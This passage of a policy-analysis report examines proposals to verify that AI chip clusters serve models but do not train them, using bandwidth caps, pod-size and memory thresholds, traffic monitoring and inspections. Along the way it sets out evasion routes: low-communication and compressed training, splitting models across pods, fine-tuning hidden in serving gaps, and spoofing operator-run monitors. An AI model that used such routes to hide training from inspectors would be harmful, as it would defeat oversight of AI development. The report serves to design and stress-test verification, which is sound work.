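Scher and Thiergart would apply the limit through network equipment, so it could cover chips already in use. A physical switch on each pod's connection would set the bandwidth to either a normal level, such as 400 Gbit/s, or a very low one, such as 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors would check the switch with cameras and random visits. A pod might also need an enclosure that blocks radio signals, because even a 5G phone's bandwidth could be enough for some kinds of distributed training.

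Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips per pod as a size that should allow efficient serving without allowing large training runs. They estimate that about ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but that larger groups serve them more efficiently. The figure of 128, however, comes from training, where that many H100s held each copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B during most of its pre-training. Their throughput figures for serving come from a group of 16 GPUs, so the example does not show that serving this model efficiently takes 128.

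To set the cap, they compare the traffic that training and serving would each send across the pod's boundary. In each training step, a pod processes 131,072 tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, and each GPU performs about 400 trillion operations per second in practice:

time per step = (131,072 × 6 × 405 × 10^9) / (128 × 400 × 10^12) = 6.2 seconds

The pod must send and receive about 810 GB of gradients in that time, or 131 GB per second in each direction. For serving, 16 GPUs process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary:

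serving traffic = (5,000 / 16) × 128 × 17/8 = 85,000 bytes per second

By this estimate, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving. But a developer trying to evade the cap would use training methods that need less. In methods such as DiLoCo, each copy trains alone for many steps before it shares its results, and other methods compress the gradients. Scher and Thiergart assume that each approach reduces traffic by a factor of 100 and that the two can be combined, which brings training down to 13.1 MB per second. A cap of 125 KB per second would still make such a run take about 100 times as long, which is their goal, and would leave serving about 50% more bandwidth than it needs.

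They call the factor of 10,000 a large source of error. The evidence for less frequent sharing comes mainly from models of up to about a billion parameters, and the evidence for compression comes from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

A developer could also put different layers of one model in different pods. The pods would exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. These results need a few thousand to tens of thousands of times as much bandwidth as the tokens themselves. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, the cap limits such a run to 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that to 1,250, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

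But the cap seems too low for newer models. DeepSeek's service received 608 billion input tokens a day on an average of 1,814 GPUs, or about 500,000 tokens per second for every 128 GPUs. At 17 bits per token, that takes about 1.06 MB per second, more than eight times the cap. DeepSeek's model uses fewer than a tenth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B, so each chip processes many more tokens. Compressing the text to two bits per token would barely bring this traffic within the limit. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens can be compressed to less than one bit each, and present their cap only as an illustration.

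The cap also makes it impractical to run prefill and decode in separate pods. At 125 KB per second, transferring the 290 MB KV cache for a 4,096-token prompt would take about 39 minutes. A disaggregated replica would therefore need its prefill and decode units in the same pod.

Loading a model takes even longer, about 75 days for Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow normal bandwidth occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Because the limit could be switched off, it would be easy to relax if large training runs became safe, but a government could also easily abandon the agreement.

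### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic from training and serving on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. Scher supervised the project, so it is not an independent check on his proposal.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter MoE model | 2–3 GB/s |
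| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text serving | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Up to 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |

Ordinary training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second for this setup. All three kinds of serving stayed below that limit once the model was loaded, but image generation came fairly close to it even though the servers received only one request every two seconds. A busier service or a larger pod would need a higher limit, and they recommend adjusting it to the service.

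Their system also raises an alert if traffic exceeds 2 GB in an hour. A server generating images nonstop at its peak rate of 700 kB per second would exceed that limit, since it would produce 2.5 GB in an hour.

The system detected the low-communication training run, which was the only evasion attempt tested. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts were still far above any that serving produced.

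A hard limit would slow low-communication training much less than ordinary training. At 1 MB per second, an ordinary run would take about 116 days to transfer its 10 TB, while a low-communication run would take only 28 hours to transfer its 100 GB. Without a limit, the ordinary run would transfer its data at 2 GB per second and finish in about 80 minutes. Under the limit, the low-communication run would therefore take roughly 20 times as long as unrestricted ordinary training, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. This is only a rough comparison on a small model, and the limit used here allows each chip 500 times as much traffic as theirs does.

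The text-serving result has a more basic limitation because the model ran on a single server, so the traffic between servers included no communication within a replica. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they used small models and that production systems often spread a model over dozens of GPUs in many nodes. By Mazurek and Schreiber's formula, a decode GPU at DeepSeek's live rate of 1,850 tokens per second exchanges roughly 22 GB per second with other GPUs, more than either server sent in the training tests. A cap on each eight-GPU server's outside traffic would therefore stop DeepSeek's decode unit from working. The cap separates serving from training only if the pod contains the whole replica.

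For production systems, Sarbakysh and Moskvin rely on an estimate for DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take 1.342 TB in 16-bit form, and each copy has to send and receive that amount at every training step. With a step of 10 seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11. For serving, they assume a 72-GPU pod that processes 10,000 tokens per second per GPU at two bytes per token:

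serving traffic = 72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

They round this to 10^6, so training would need about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as serving. Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction for low-communication training would shrink that gap to about tenfold. The 72-GPU pod would exceed the experiment's limit of 1 MB per second, so that limit does not carry over to production systems.

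Coding agents could need more bandwidth than this estimate assumes. In SemiAnalysis's test on a GB300 rack, each GPU processed about 103,000 tokens per second, nearly all of them from earlier in the conversation and already stored by the system. If agents sent the whole conversation again with each request, the rack would receive about 15 MB per second at two bytes per token. An operator could avoid most of this traffic by keeping the conversation in the pod and having agents send only the new text.

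Some kinds of training also need less communication than the ones Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on tasks, consists largely of generating answers, with relatively little conventional training. Developers can also choose to adjust only a small fraction of a model's weights, which leaves fewer gradients to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether a bandwidth limit would prevent either kind of training.

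Their monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so they call it "trivially spoofable". They see it as a first step that a company could adopt voluntarily within a few weeks, and leave more secure versions to later work. They also report that Amodo has built a prototype that uses programmable network processors to limit bandwidth for individual server trays. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company as a hardware engineering firm whose main project is a different kind of check, in which a verifier records a pod's traffic and repeats some of the computation to confirm what the chips were doing.

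### Lucid Computing's rack-sized pod

Lucid Computing would make each pod just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. Its example is a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, which it estimates at 6 trillion parameters without giving a source. SemiAnalysis estimates closer to 3 trillion for Fable 5, also without a source. At 8 bits each, 6 trillion parameters take 6 TB, so one GB200 NVL72 rack could hold them and have about 7 TB left for the KV cache. Lucid assumes that a replica needs one whole rack and never has to exchange data with another.

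Unlike the earlier designs, this one is meant to stop developers only from training models much larger than today's, not from training a model that fits in one pod. Besides the traffic cap, it has two features that make larger models hard to train.

One is the pod's limited memory. Training takes more memory per parameter than serving because the chips must also store gradients and other temporary data. Lucid estimates that a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the permitted size, would need at least 480 TB. That is the HBM of 36 racks, or 16 racks if the developer also used their CPU memory. Most low-communication methods assume that each group of well-connected chips can hold a full copy of the model, but a single pod could not hold a model this large.

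The other is a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods could not contact each other directly, so a developer who split a model's layers across pods could not reliably send intermediate results to the pod that needed them.

Lucid derives the cap from the most traffic that a fully used rack could need. It calculates that the rack could process up to 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At four bytes per token, with a generous allowance for network overhead, text would take 5 to 6 MB per second, and requests with many images could take 30 to 60 MB per second. Lucid roughly doubles the highest figure to get a cap of 125 MB per second. This cap is 1,000 times as high as Scher and Thiergart's for a smaller number of chips, and at least 20 times what a text-only service would need. A lower cap for text-only pods would make evasion correspondingly harder.

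### How large the cost penalty would be

Lucid claims that training a 60-trillion-parameter model in such pods would take at least 350 times as much GPU time as it would without restrictions. The claim comes from an appendix that the company generated with an AI research tool. The appendix calculates the penalty as

penalty = (normal speed × data exchanged per token) / (cap × share of pods that can use a message)

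In the case closest to the claim, an unrestricted rack would process 12,000 training tokens per second. The model is spread over 16 racks, so each token crosses 15 boundaries in each direction, 30 in all, with about 8 KB of compressed data each time. Only one in 16 pods can use a given message:

penalty = (12,000 × 30 × 8,000) / (125,000,000 × 1/16) = about 370

The appendix gives other results for other assumptions.

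| Training method or assumption | GPU time compared with unrestricted training |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary large-scale training, adapted to the pods | 10,000–100,000 times, and at least 1,000 |
| Low-communication methods, central estimate | 1,500–8,000 times |
| Low-communication methods, cautious estimate | 350–400 times |
| The same, if two unproven techniques also work | About 140 times |
| The owner controls which pods share a router | As low as about 25 times |

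The appendix's headline figure is only "at least 100x", but the last row contradicts it. To rule out the case in that row, the appendix recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and change the assignment regularly.

The calculation also appears to use the wrong speed for a GB200 rack. Its training and serving speeds both imply that the rack performs 720 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, which is the sparse rate. Using the more realistic dense rate would halve the normal training speed and reduce the penalty from 370 to about 185. Lucid could restore the original penalty by also halving the cap, which is based on the same rack speed.

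Even the corrected penalty would be large. The appendix calculates that a training run of 10^27 operations would take 10,000 capped racks, or 720,000 GPUs, about four years. The correction does not shorten that time, because it lowers only the speed of unrestricted training. Diverting that many GPUs in secret would be hard. Smaller models would incur a smaller penalty. A model only twice the permitted size would fit in fewer pods, so each token would cross fewer boundaries and a randomly routed message would reach a useful pod more often.

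### What the design would cost an honest operator

Random routing would be expensive for coding agents and other services with long conversations, because each new request would probably reach a pod whose KV cache lacks the earlier conversation. In the SemiAnalysis test where 96% of the input could have come from the cache, the chips would process about 25 times as many input tokens without the cache. Lucid allows for this repeated traffic when it sets the cap but does not estimate the cost of the extra computation, and says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

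Operators could not easily solve the problem by moving the KV cache between pods. Even if the design allowed direct transfers, a 125 MB/s connection could carry a KV cache the size of DeepSeek-V3's for only about 1,800 tokens per second. Lucid's figure for a rack's prefill capacity is 250 times that.

The pods would also be allowed only to answer requests. To search the web or run a program, an agent would have to hand the task to a computer outside the pod, which would return the result as a new request. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement, but one that most developers could probably meet with modest changes to their software. It would disrupt research more, because engineers there often change software while it is running and need direct access to data.

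Nobody has built the complete system or tried to defeat it. Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology and so has a commercial interest in the idea's success, plans a proof of concept for adversarial testing. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a status report by Amodo that rates physical security, audits and checks on installed network equipment as "not on track". Amodo was assessing systems that repeat a pod's computation, but a traffic cap also works only if inspectors can trust that no undeclared connection leaves the pod.

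## How the thresholds fare against disclosed replica sizes

In the published cases, the smallest group of chips that can answer a request ranges from 2 to 400. The table lists each replica's total memory and the size of the scale-up domain its chips belong to. "Shared" means prefill and decode run on the same chips.

| Model and chips | Prefill unit | Decode unit | Smallest working replica | Total HBM | Scale-up domain |
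| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, H800, December 2024 | 32 | 320 | 352 | 28.2 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, H800, March 2025 | 32 | 144 | 176 | 14.1 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek's model with SGLang, H100 | 32 | 72 | 104 | 8.3 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB200, 164 tokens per second per user | 4 | 32 | 36 | 6.7 TB | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB200, 286 tokens per second per user | 4 | 8 | 12 | 2.2 TB | 72 |
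| V4-Pro, GB200 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 3.0 TB | 72 |
| V4-Pro for coding agents, GB300 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 6.7 TB | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with CloudMatrix-Infer, Ascend 910C | 16 | 160 | 176 | | 384 |
| xDeepServe production example, Ascend 910C | 16 | 64 | 80 | | 384 |
| xDeepServe's largest layout, Ascend 910C | 16 | 384 | 400 | | 384 |
| PaLM 540B, TPU v4 | shared | shared | 64 | 2.2 TB | 4,096 |
| Qwen3.5, Ironwood | shared | shared | 4 | 0.8 TB | 9,216 |
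| V4-Pro, H20 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 2.7 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, H200 | shared | shared | 8 | 1.1 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in 4-bit form, GB300 | shared | shared | 2 | 0.6 TB | 72 |

The memory column leaves out Huawei's chips because the xDeepServe paper gives only a vague total for them. The 400-chip case assumes a prefill instance of the usual 16 chips. Chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory are outside this range, since DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of more than a thousand Groq chips.

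DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models are at both ends of the range of disclosed replica sizes, so model size alone does not determine replica size. The type of chip, the speed each user gets and conversation length matter at least as much.

### Training clusters for comparison

Training clusters are usually much larger than replicas. Nvidia trained an internal two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s, according to the Russian trade report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). That is 31 times as many chips as the largest replica uses. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the largest entries in a recent round of an industry training-speed benchmark used 10,240 GB300s and 8,192 Ironwood chips.

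These were demonstrations, and commercial training runs may be much larger. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes a cluster in Ohio that Meta plans to expand to about a million GPUs across several buildings. Meta has already used the cluster's first stage to train its Muse Wonder models.

Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and permits that the largest data centre site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Hardwareluxx counts 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s there. But a site can run many jobs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so these totals are upper limits on the size of a single training run.

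A threshold of a few thousand chips would therefore separate one replica from one large training run, but it may not separate serving from training, because an operator usually has many replicas on the same network. DeepSeek served its users on up to 2,224 H800s and trained V3 on 2,048. A threshold of 2,100 chips would have covered the serving fleet at its peak but not the training cluster.

Training can also use far fewer chips. Nvidia trained the same two-trillion-parameter model on 512 GB300s, with sequences of one million tokens. That is only 28% more chips than Huawei's largest serving layout uses.

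Limits on traffic or pod size might still work where a simple chip count fails. The next three calculations test this using arithmetic from published figures, not measurements of a system under such a limit.

### Where the boundary has to lie

DeepSeek's decode unit shows what a traffic limit between servers would do to a large replica. Zuo and colleagues give the size of the messages for DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's chips. It takes 7.5 KB to send a token's data to one expert and 14 KB to return the result. With eight experts in each of 58 layers,

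traffic per token = 58 × 8 × 21.5 KB = about 10 MB

At DeepSeek's live rate of 1,850 output tokens per second per decode GPU, each GPU sends up to about 18 GB per second and receives the same amount. This is slightly less than the 22 GB per second from Mazurek and Schreiber's formula.

The calculation assumes that DeepSeek's messages are the same size as Huawei's, that the load is even, and that the model makes one pass per output token. It also assumes that every expert is on another GPU, which is nearly true when the experts are spread over 144 GPUs.

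In a decode unit of 18 servers with eight GPUs each, about 17 of every 18 messages go to another server, so each server sends about 140 GB per second to the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experimental limit of 1 MB per second between servers is 1/140,000 of that rate. Under that limit, a server that normally produces 14,800 tokens per second would produce one token about every nine seconds.

More economical software would not solve the problem. If several of a token's experts are on the same server, the operator can send the token's data there once instead of several times. A formula from Liu gives the average number of different servers that hold a token's eight experts:

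18 × (1 − (17/18)^8) = 6.6

Sending one copy to each server would therefore save only about 17% of the traffic. Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication, but each token's intermediate results still take about 14 KB in 16-bit form, so a limit of 1 MB per second would allow only about 70 tokens per second, including prompt tokens.

The same limit is much less restrictive around the whole replica, because only text would cross that boundary. A 32-GPU prefill unit receives about 295,000 prompt tokens per second, including cached ones, and the decode unit produces up to 266,000. At two bytes per token, that is 0.59 MB per second in and up to 0.53 MB out, so a limit of 1 MB per second is just high enough.

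A balanced group has 3.3 prefill units for each decode unit and would receive about 1.9 MB per second. The operator would have to compress the text or ask for a limit twice as high. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's procedure, the default limit is 1 to 10 Mbit/s, and an operator can negotiate a higher one by showing a need for it.

Moving the boundary from the server to the replica thus reduces the traffic that serving needs by a factor of roughly 100,000, so a rule has to define the boundary at least as carefully as the limit. Even "one rack" is ambiguous, because Hardwareluxx reports that Meta divides some of its 72-GPU GB200 systems between two racks of 36. A cap on each rack would split a single scale-up domain in those systems.

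### Prefill and decode in the same pod

The boundary also has to enclose both phases of serving, because the KV cache passed between them is much larger than the text. DeepSeek's prefill GPUs each processed 4,026 new tokens per second, and the cache takes about 70 KB per token:

handover = 32 × 4,026 × 70 KB = about 9 GB per second

Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gbit/s is 125 MB per second, so the prefill unit would need about 72 times the bandwidth the cap allows. This assumes that the cache is 16-bit and that only the newly computed part has to cross the boundary. But the decode unit needs the cache for the whole prompt. If the prefill unit also has to send the part it read from storage, the traffic rises to about 21 GB per second, or 165 times the cap.

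Newer models reduce the problem but don't remove it. For very long contexts, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's. If DeepSeek's prefill unit handed over a tenth as much data at the same speed, it would still exceed the cap sevenfold.

Raising the cap enough to allow the handover would remove most of the protection against training. In Lucid Computing's formula, the penalty for training across pods is inversely proportional to the cap. A cap 72 times as high would reduce the penalty from about 370 to about 5, or to less than 3 using the rack's dense arithmetic rate.

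A service like DeepSeek's, which runs prefill and decode on separate chips, therefore needs a pod of at least 176 H800s, and about 250 to keep both phases busy. An operator could avoid the handover by running both phases on the same chips, but they can then slow each other down. Such a cap would make it impractical to run some prefill on older servers outside the supernode, as Huawei Cloud does.

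A replica needs a smaller pod on newer chips. The GB200 replicas in the table have 12 to 36 GPUs, so a 72-GPU rack can hold at least two of them. The 176 H800s and the GB200 rack have similar total memory and compute, despite the difference in chip count. The H800s have 14.1 TB of memory and perform 348 PFLOPS in dense 8-bit arithmetic, using the per-chip rate that Liu gives. The rack has 13.4 TB, according to NVIDIA, and performs 360 PFLOPS, using SemiAnalysis' per-chip rate.

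### Training a model inside one pod

A pod large enough to serve a model efficiently can also train one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, at about six operations per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters:

V3's pre-training = 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

If a GB200 rack runs at 40% of its dense 8-bit rate,

operations per year = 0.4 × 3.6 × 10^17 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds = 4.5 × 10^24

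On that assumption, one rack could repeat V3's pre-training in about nine months. But 40% of the 8-bit rate is probably too optimistic. Lucid Computing bases the figure partly on Meta's Llama 3 405B, which reached 38% to 43% of its chips' 16-bit rate, which is half their 8-bit rate. The table compares the 40% assumption with speeds developers have achieved.

| Basis for the training speed | Share of dense 8-bit rate | Operations per rack in a year | Time to repeat V3's pre-training |
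| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucid Computing's assumption | 40% | 4.5 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| Nvidia, sequences of 8,000 tokens | 25% | 2.9 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Nvidia, on 12,288 GB300s | 21% | 2.4 × 10^24 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek, when it trained V3 | 17% | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20 months |

Nvidia's speeds are for the GB300, which has the same 8-bit rate as the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. If Nvidia trained in 16-bit arithmetic, an 8-bit run could be faster. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, which implies a speed of 343 trillion operations per second for each H800.

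The model would also fit in the rack's 13.4 TB of memory during training. Training takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 671 billion parameters needs 5.4 to 10.7 TB. The lower figure assumes aggressive use of 8-bit formats, and the higher one leaves 2.7 TB for intermediate results.

DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million GPU-hours provides a check that does not depend on arithmetic rates. The same training would take 347 days on the 320 GPUs of the December 2024 decode unit. On the 176 GPUs of the later replica, it would take 631 days, or about 21 months, which is close to the slowest estimate for the rack. Both estimates assume that the GPUs would train as efficiently in a small group as they did in the full cluster of 2,048.

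A rack-sized pod can therefore train a V3-class model in roughly 9 to 20 months, and only the training data needs to cross the pod's boundary. One copy of the text is tens of terabytes, which a 125 MB/s connection could carry in several days.

Larger scale-up domains allow much more training. Running at 17% to 40% of its 8-bit rate, a CloudMatrix384 could repeat V3's pre-training in 5 to 13 months. At the same efficiency, a full Ironwood pod could reach 10^26 operations, the US reporting threshold for models, in two to five months. A rule that accepted any vendor's scale-up domain as one pod would therefore allow frontier-scale training inside some domains.

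### Fine-tuning inside a running service

An operator can train a model while still serving users. Balmau, Banka and colleagues (2026) found in *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* that, even after load balancing, GPUs spend 8% to 13% of prefill time waiting for the busiest one. Their system, BubbleTea, uses these gaps to fine-tune the model it is serving.

The serving software learns how many tokens each GPU will receive before the experts start work, so BubbleTea can predict each gap:

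gap = time per block × (blocks on the busiest GPU − blocks on this GPU)

A block is a fixed number of tokens that the chip processes together. The prediction is typically off by 9 microseconds, or about 7% of a gap. BubbleTea fills the gap with pieces of training that take at most 50 microseconds each, and starts none in the last 60 microseconds. The gaps in decode are too short for this, so the system trains alongside decode and in idle periods instead.

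BubbleTea uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. It uses the weights already loaded for serving, so it does not need memory for a second copy of the model.

Balmau and colleagues tested the system on four A100s with three models of up to 30 billion parameters. In one test under heavy load, it processed one training example per second while users waited 1% longer for the first token and 4% longer for each later one. At that rate, one pass through the test's 52,000 training examples would take about 14 hours. In 50 of 63 test workloads, both waits stayed within 10% of those for serving alone.

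None of the proposed thresholds would detect this training. The replica has the same number of chips and the same memory as before, and training it adds no regular traffic across the pod's boundary. Users would barely notice a difference.

The amount of training is limited but not negligible. In a simulation, Balmau and colleagues could use 43% to 45% of the gap time, or 3% to 6% of prefill time. If a GB200 rack spent 5% of its time on fine-tuning at the training speeds in the previous table, it would perform 1 to 2.3 × 10^23 operations in a year. This would meet or exceed the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. The estimate is rough because nobody has published a test of BubbleTea on a rack or with a model of DeepSeek's size.

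Several pods might also fine-tune one adapter together, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this. Under their alert threshold of 2 GB an hour, pods could exchange a hypothetical 100 MB adapter almost 20 times an hour. They would still have to avoid the alert for bursts above 1 MB per second.

### The defenders' reply

Lucid Computing does not claim to prevent any of this. It leaves smaller models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one pod to a later phase, in which inspectors would repeat some of the computation.

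The reply has merit, because a pod that can repeat V3's training is still far from able to train a frontier model. Lucid uses 10^27 operations as its example of a frontier run, about 300 times V3's pre-training. At 40% of the dense 8-bit rate, one rack would need 220 years for such a run. Finishing in three months would take about 880 racks, or 63,000 GPUs, all exchanging data.

Whether this is good enough depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop models larger than today's, training inside one pod is a minor problem. But a rack-sized pod is far too large for the MIRI draft treaty, which would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, because one rack would pass that limit in about three to six months.

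Developers might also learn to combine many models that each fit in a pod. Lucid Computing notes that no published method for this matches the quality of training one large model, but recommends watching for progress. Separate pods could also run many small experiments at once, which might help a developer find better algorithms even if no pod trained a large model.

### False alarms and missed training

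Each type of threshold has its own errors. The table shows which serving systems each would flag or obstruct and which training each would miss.

| Threshold | Serving it would affect | Training it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 12 of the 15 replicas in the first table | Runs of up to about 5 × 10^23 operations a year |
| 2,100 chips at one site | DeepSeek's fleet at its peak | The run that produced V3 |
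| 10^20 operations per second at one site | Very large serving sites, but no single replica | Nvidia's run on 12,288 GB300s, if the rule uses 8-bit rates |
| 1 MB per second between servers | Any replica spread over servers on an ordinary network | Training and fine-tuning on one server |
| 1 Gbit/s around a pod of 72 chips | The 6 replicas in the first table with more than 72 chips | V3-scale training and fine-tuning in one pod |

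The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents covers more of the replicas than any other threshold, but it would require registration and monitoring rather than ban serving. It would exclude only the replicas that run on eight H200s, four Ironwood chips or two GB300s, and only if the owner had no other chips at the site.

The US threshold has the opposite problem. At their 8-bit rate, Nvidia's 12,288 GB300s reach only 61% of it, yet at the speed Nvidia measured, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 89 days. The executive order would still have required a report on a model trained at that scale, so the cluster rule was not the only safeguard.

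### Chips, memory or traffic

Chip count is the easiest quantity to inspect but the least informative. DeepSeek's replica has 2.4 times as many chips as a GB200 rack but about the same memory and computing power. A limit of 100 chips would forbid DeepSeek's replica and allow the rack.

A limit on memory would affect the two almost equally. It would also restrict training more than serving. Lucid's example pod serves a model with 6 trillion parameters, but its HBM could hold the data structures needed to train a model with only 0.8 to 1.7 trillion.

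A smaller memory limit might prevent training a model of V3's size. Training V3 takes at least 5.4 TB, so a pod with 5 TB of HBM would be too small. Of the 12 replicas with a memory total in the first table, seven have less than 5 TB, including V4-Pro on 16 GB200s. Operators could therefore still serve large models, though often at a higher cost and with less room for long conversations.

But a developer could move some of the training data out of HBM. A GB200 rack has another 17 TB of memory attached to its CPUs, and Lucid Computing warns that undeclared storage drives would add more. It recommends that the rules limit local storage and that operators declare all of it.

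Memory alone is also a poor measure for chips like Groq's. A 13.4 TB memory limit would allow almost 27,000 LPUs, which together would have about 90 times the 8-bit computing power of a GB200 rack. The MIRI draft avoids this loophole by limiting both memory and computing power.

Traffic separates serving from large-scale training by a factor of about 100,000 for ordinary methods, which is better than either quantity does. But measuring it doesn't show what happens inside the pod. Combining a memory limit for the pod with a limit on traffic into and out of it seems the most promising, because the memory limit restricts the models that one pod can train and the traffic limit makes it hard to join pods together.

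### Revising the limit on a schedule

Any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, but the updates needed would not all go in the same direction. DeepSeek's decode unit shrank by more than half in about two months, while the extra memory in NVIDIA's GB300 increased the size of the largest model a 72-GPU rack can train by half.

Training sites are growing much faster than replicas. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold per year. A regulator would have to raise the threshold at about that rate to cover only the largest sites, but would have to lower it as algorithms improve if the goal were to prevent a given level of capability.

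A schedule therefore has to follow from the aim of the rule. For pods, the regulator could start from the largest model that operators may serve, calculate the memory needed to serve it at a reasonable cost, and repeat the calculation for each generation of chips. Lucid Computing recommends recalculating both the traffic cap and the expected penalty for training in this way. "Reasonable cost" is the weak point, because operators know far more than regulators about what serving costs and would benefit from a larger pod.

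### Size as a trigger for inspection

A regulator could also use cluster size only to decide which clusters to inspect. An operator flagged by mistake would then face an inspection rather than lose the right to run an efficient service, so the threshold could be lower than one that triggers a ban.

A high threshold seems to require a manageable number of inspections. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, a cluster performing 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic would draw about 85 MW. Epoch AI tracks 99 data centres, most of which will draw roughly 100 MW or more when complete, though its list leaves out some sites. With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, however, inspectors would have to visit anyone with two or three servers.

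Inspectors would still need a way to tell what the chips are doing. A single visit would not be enough at a company like DeepSeek, which switches hundreds of GPUs to other work at night, and recounting the chips would not help. Inspectors would need continuous traffic records or a way to repeat some of the computation. Repeating computation might also let them find fine-tuning inside a serving replica.
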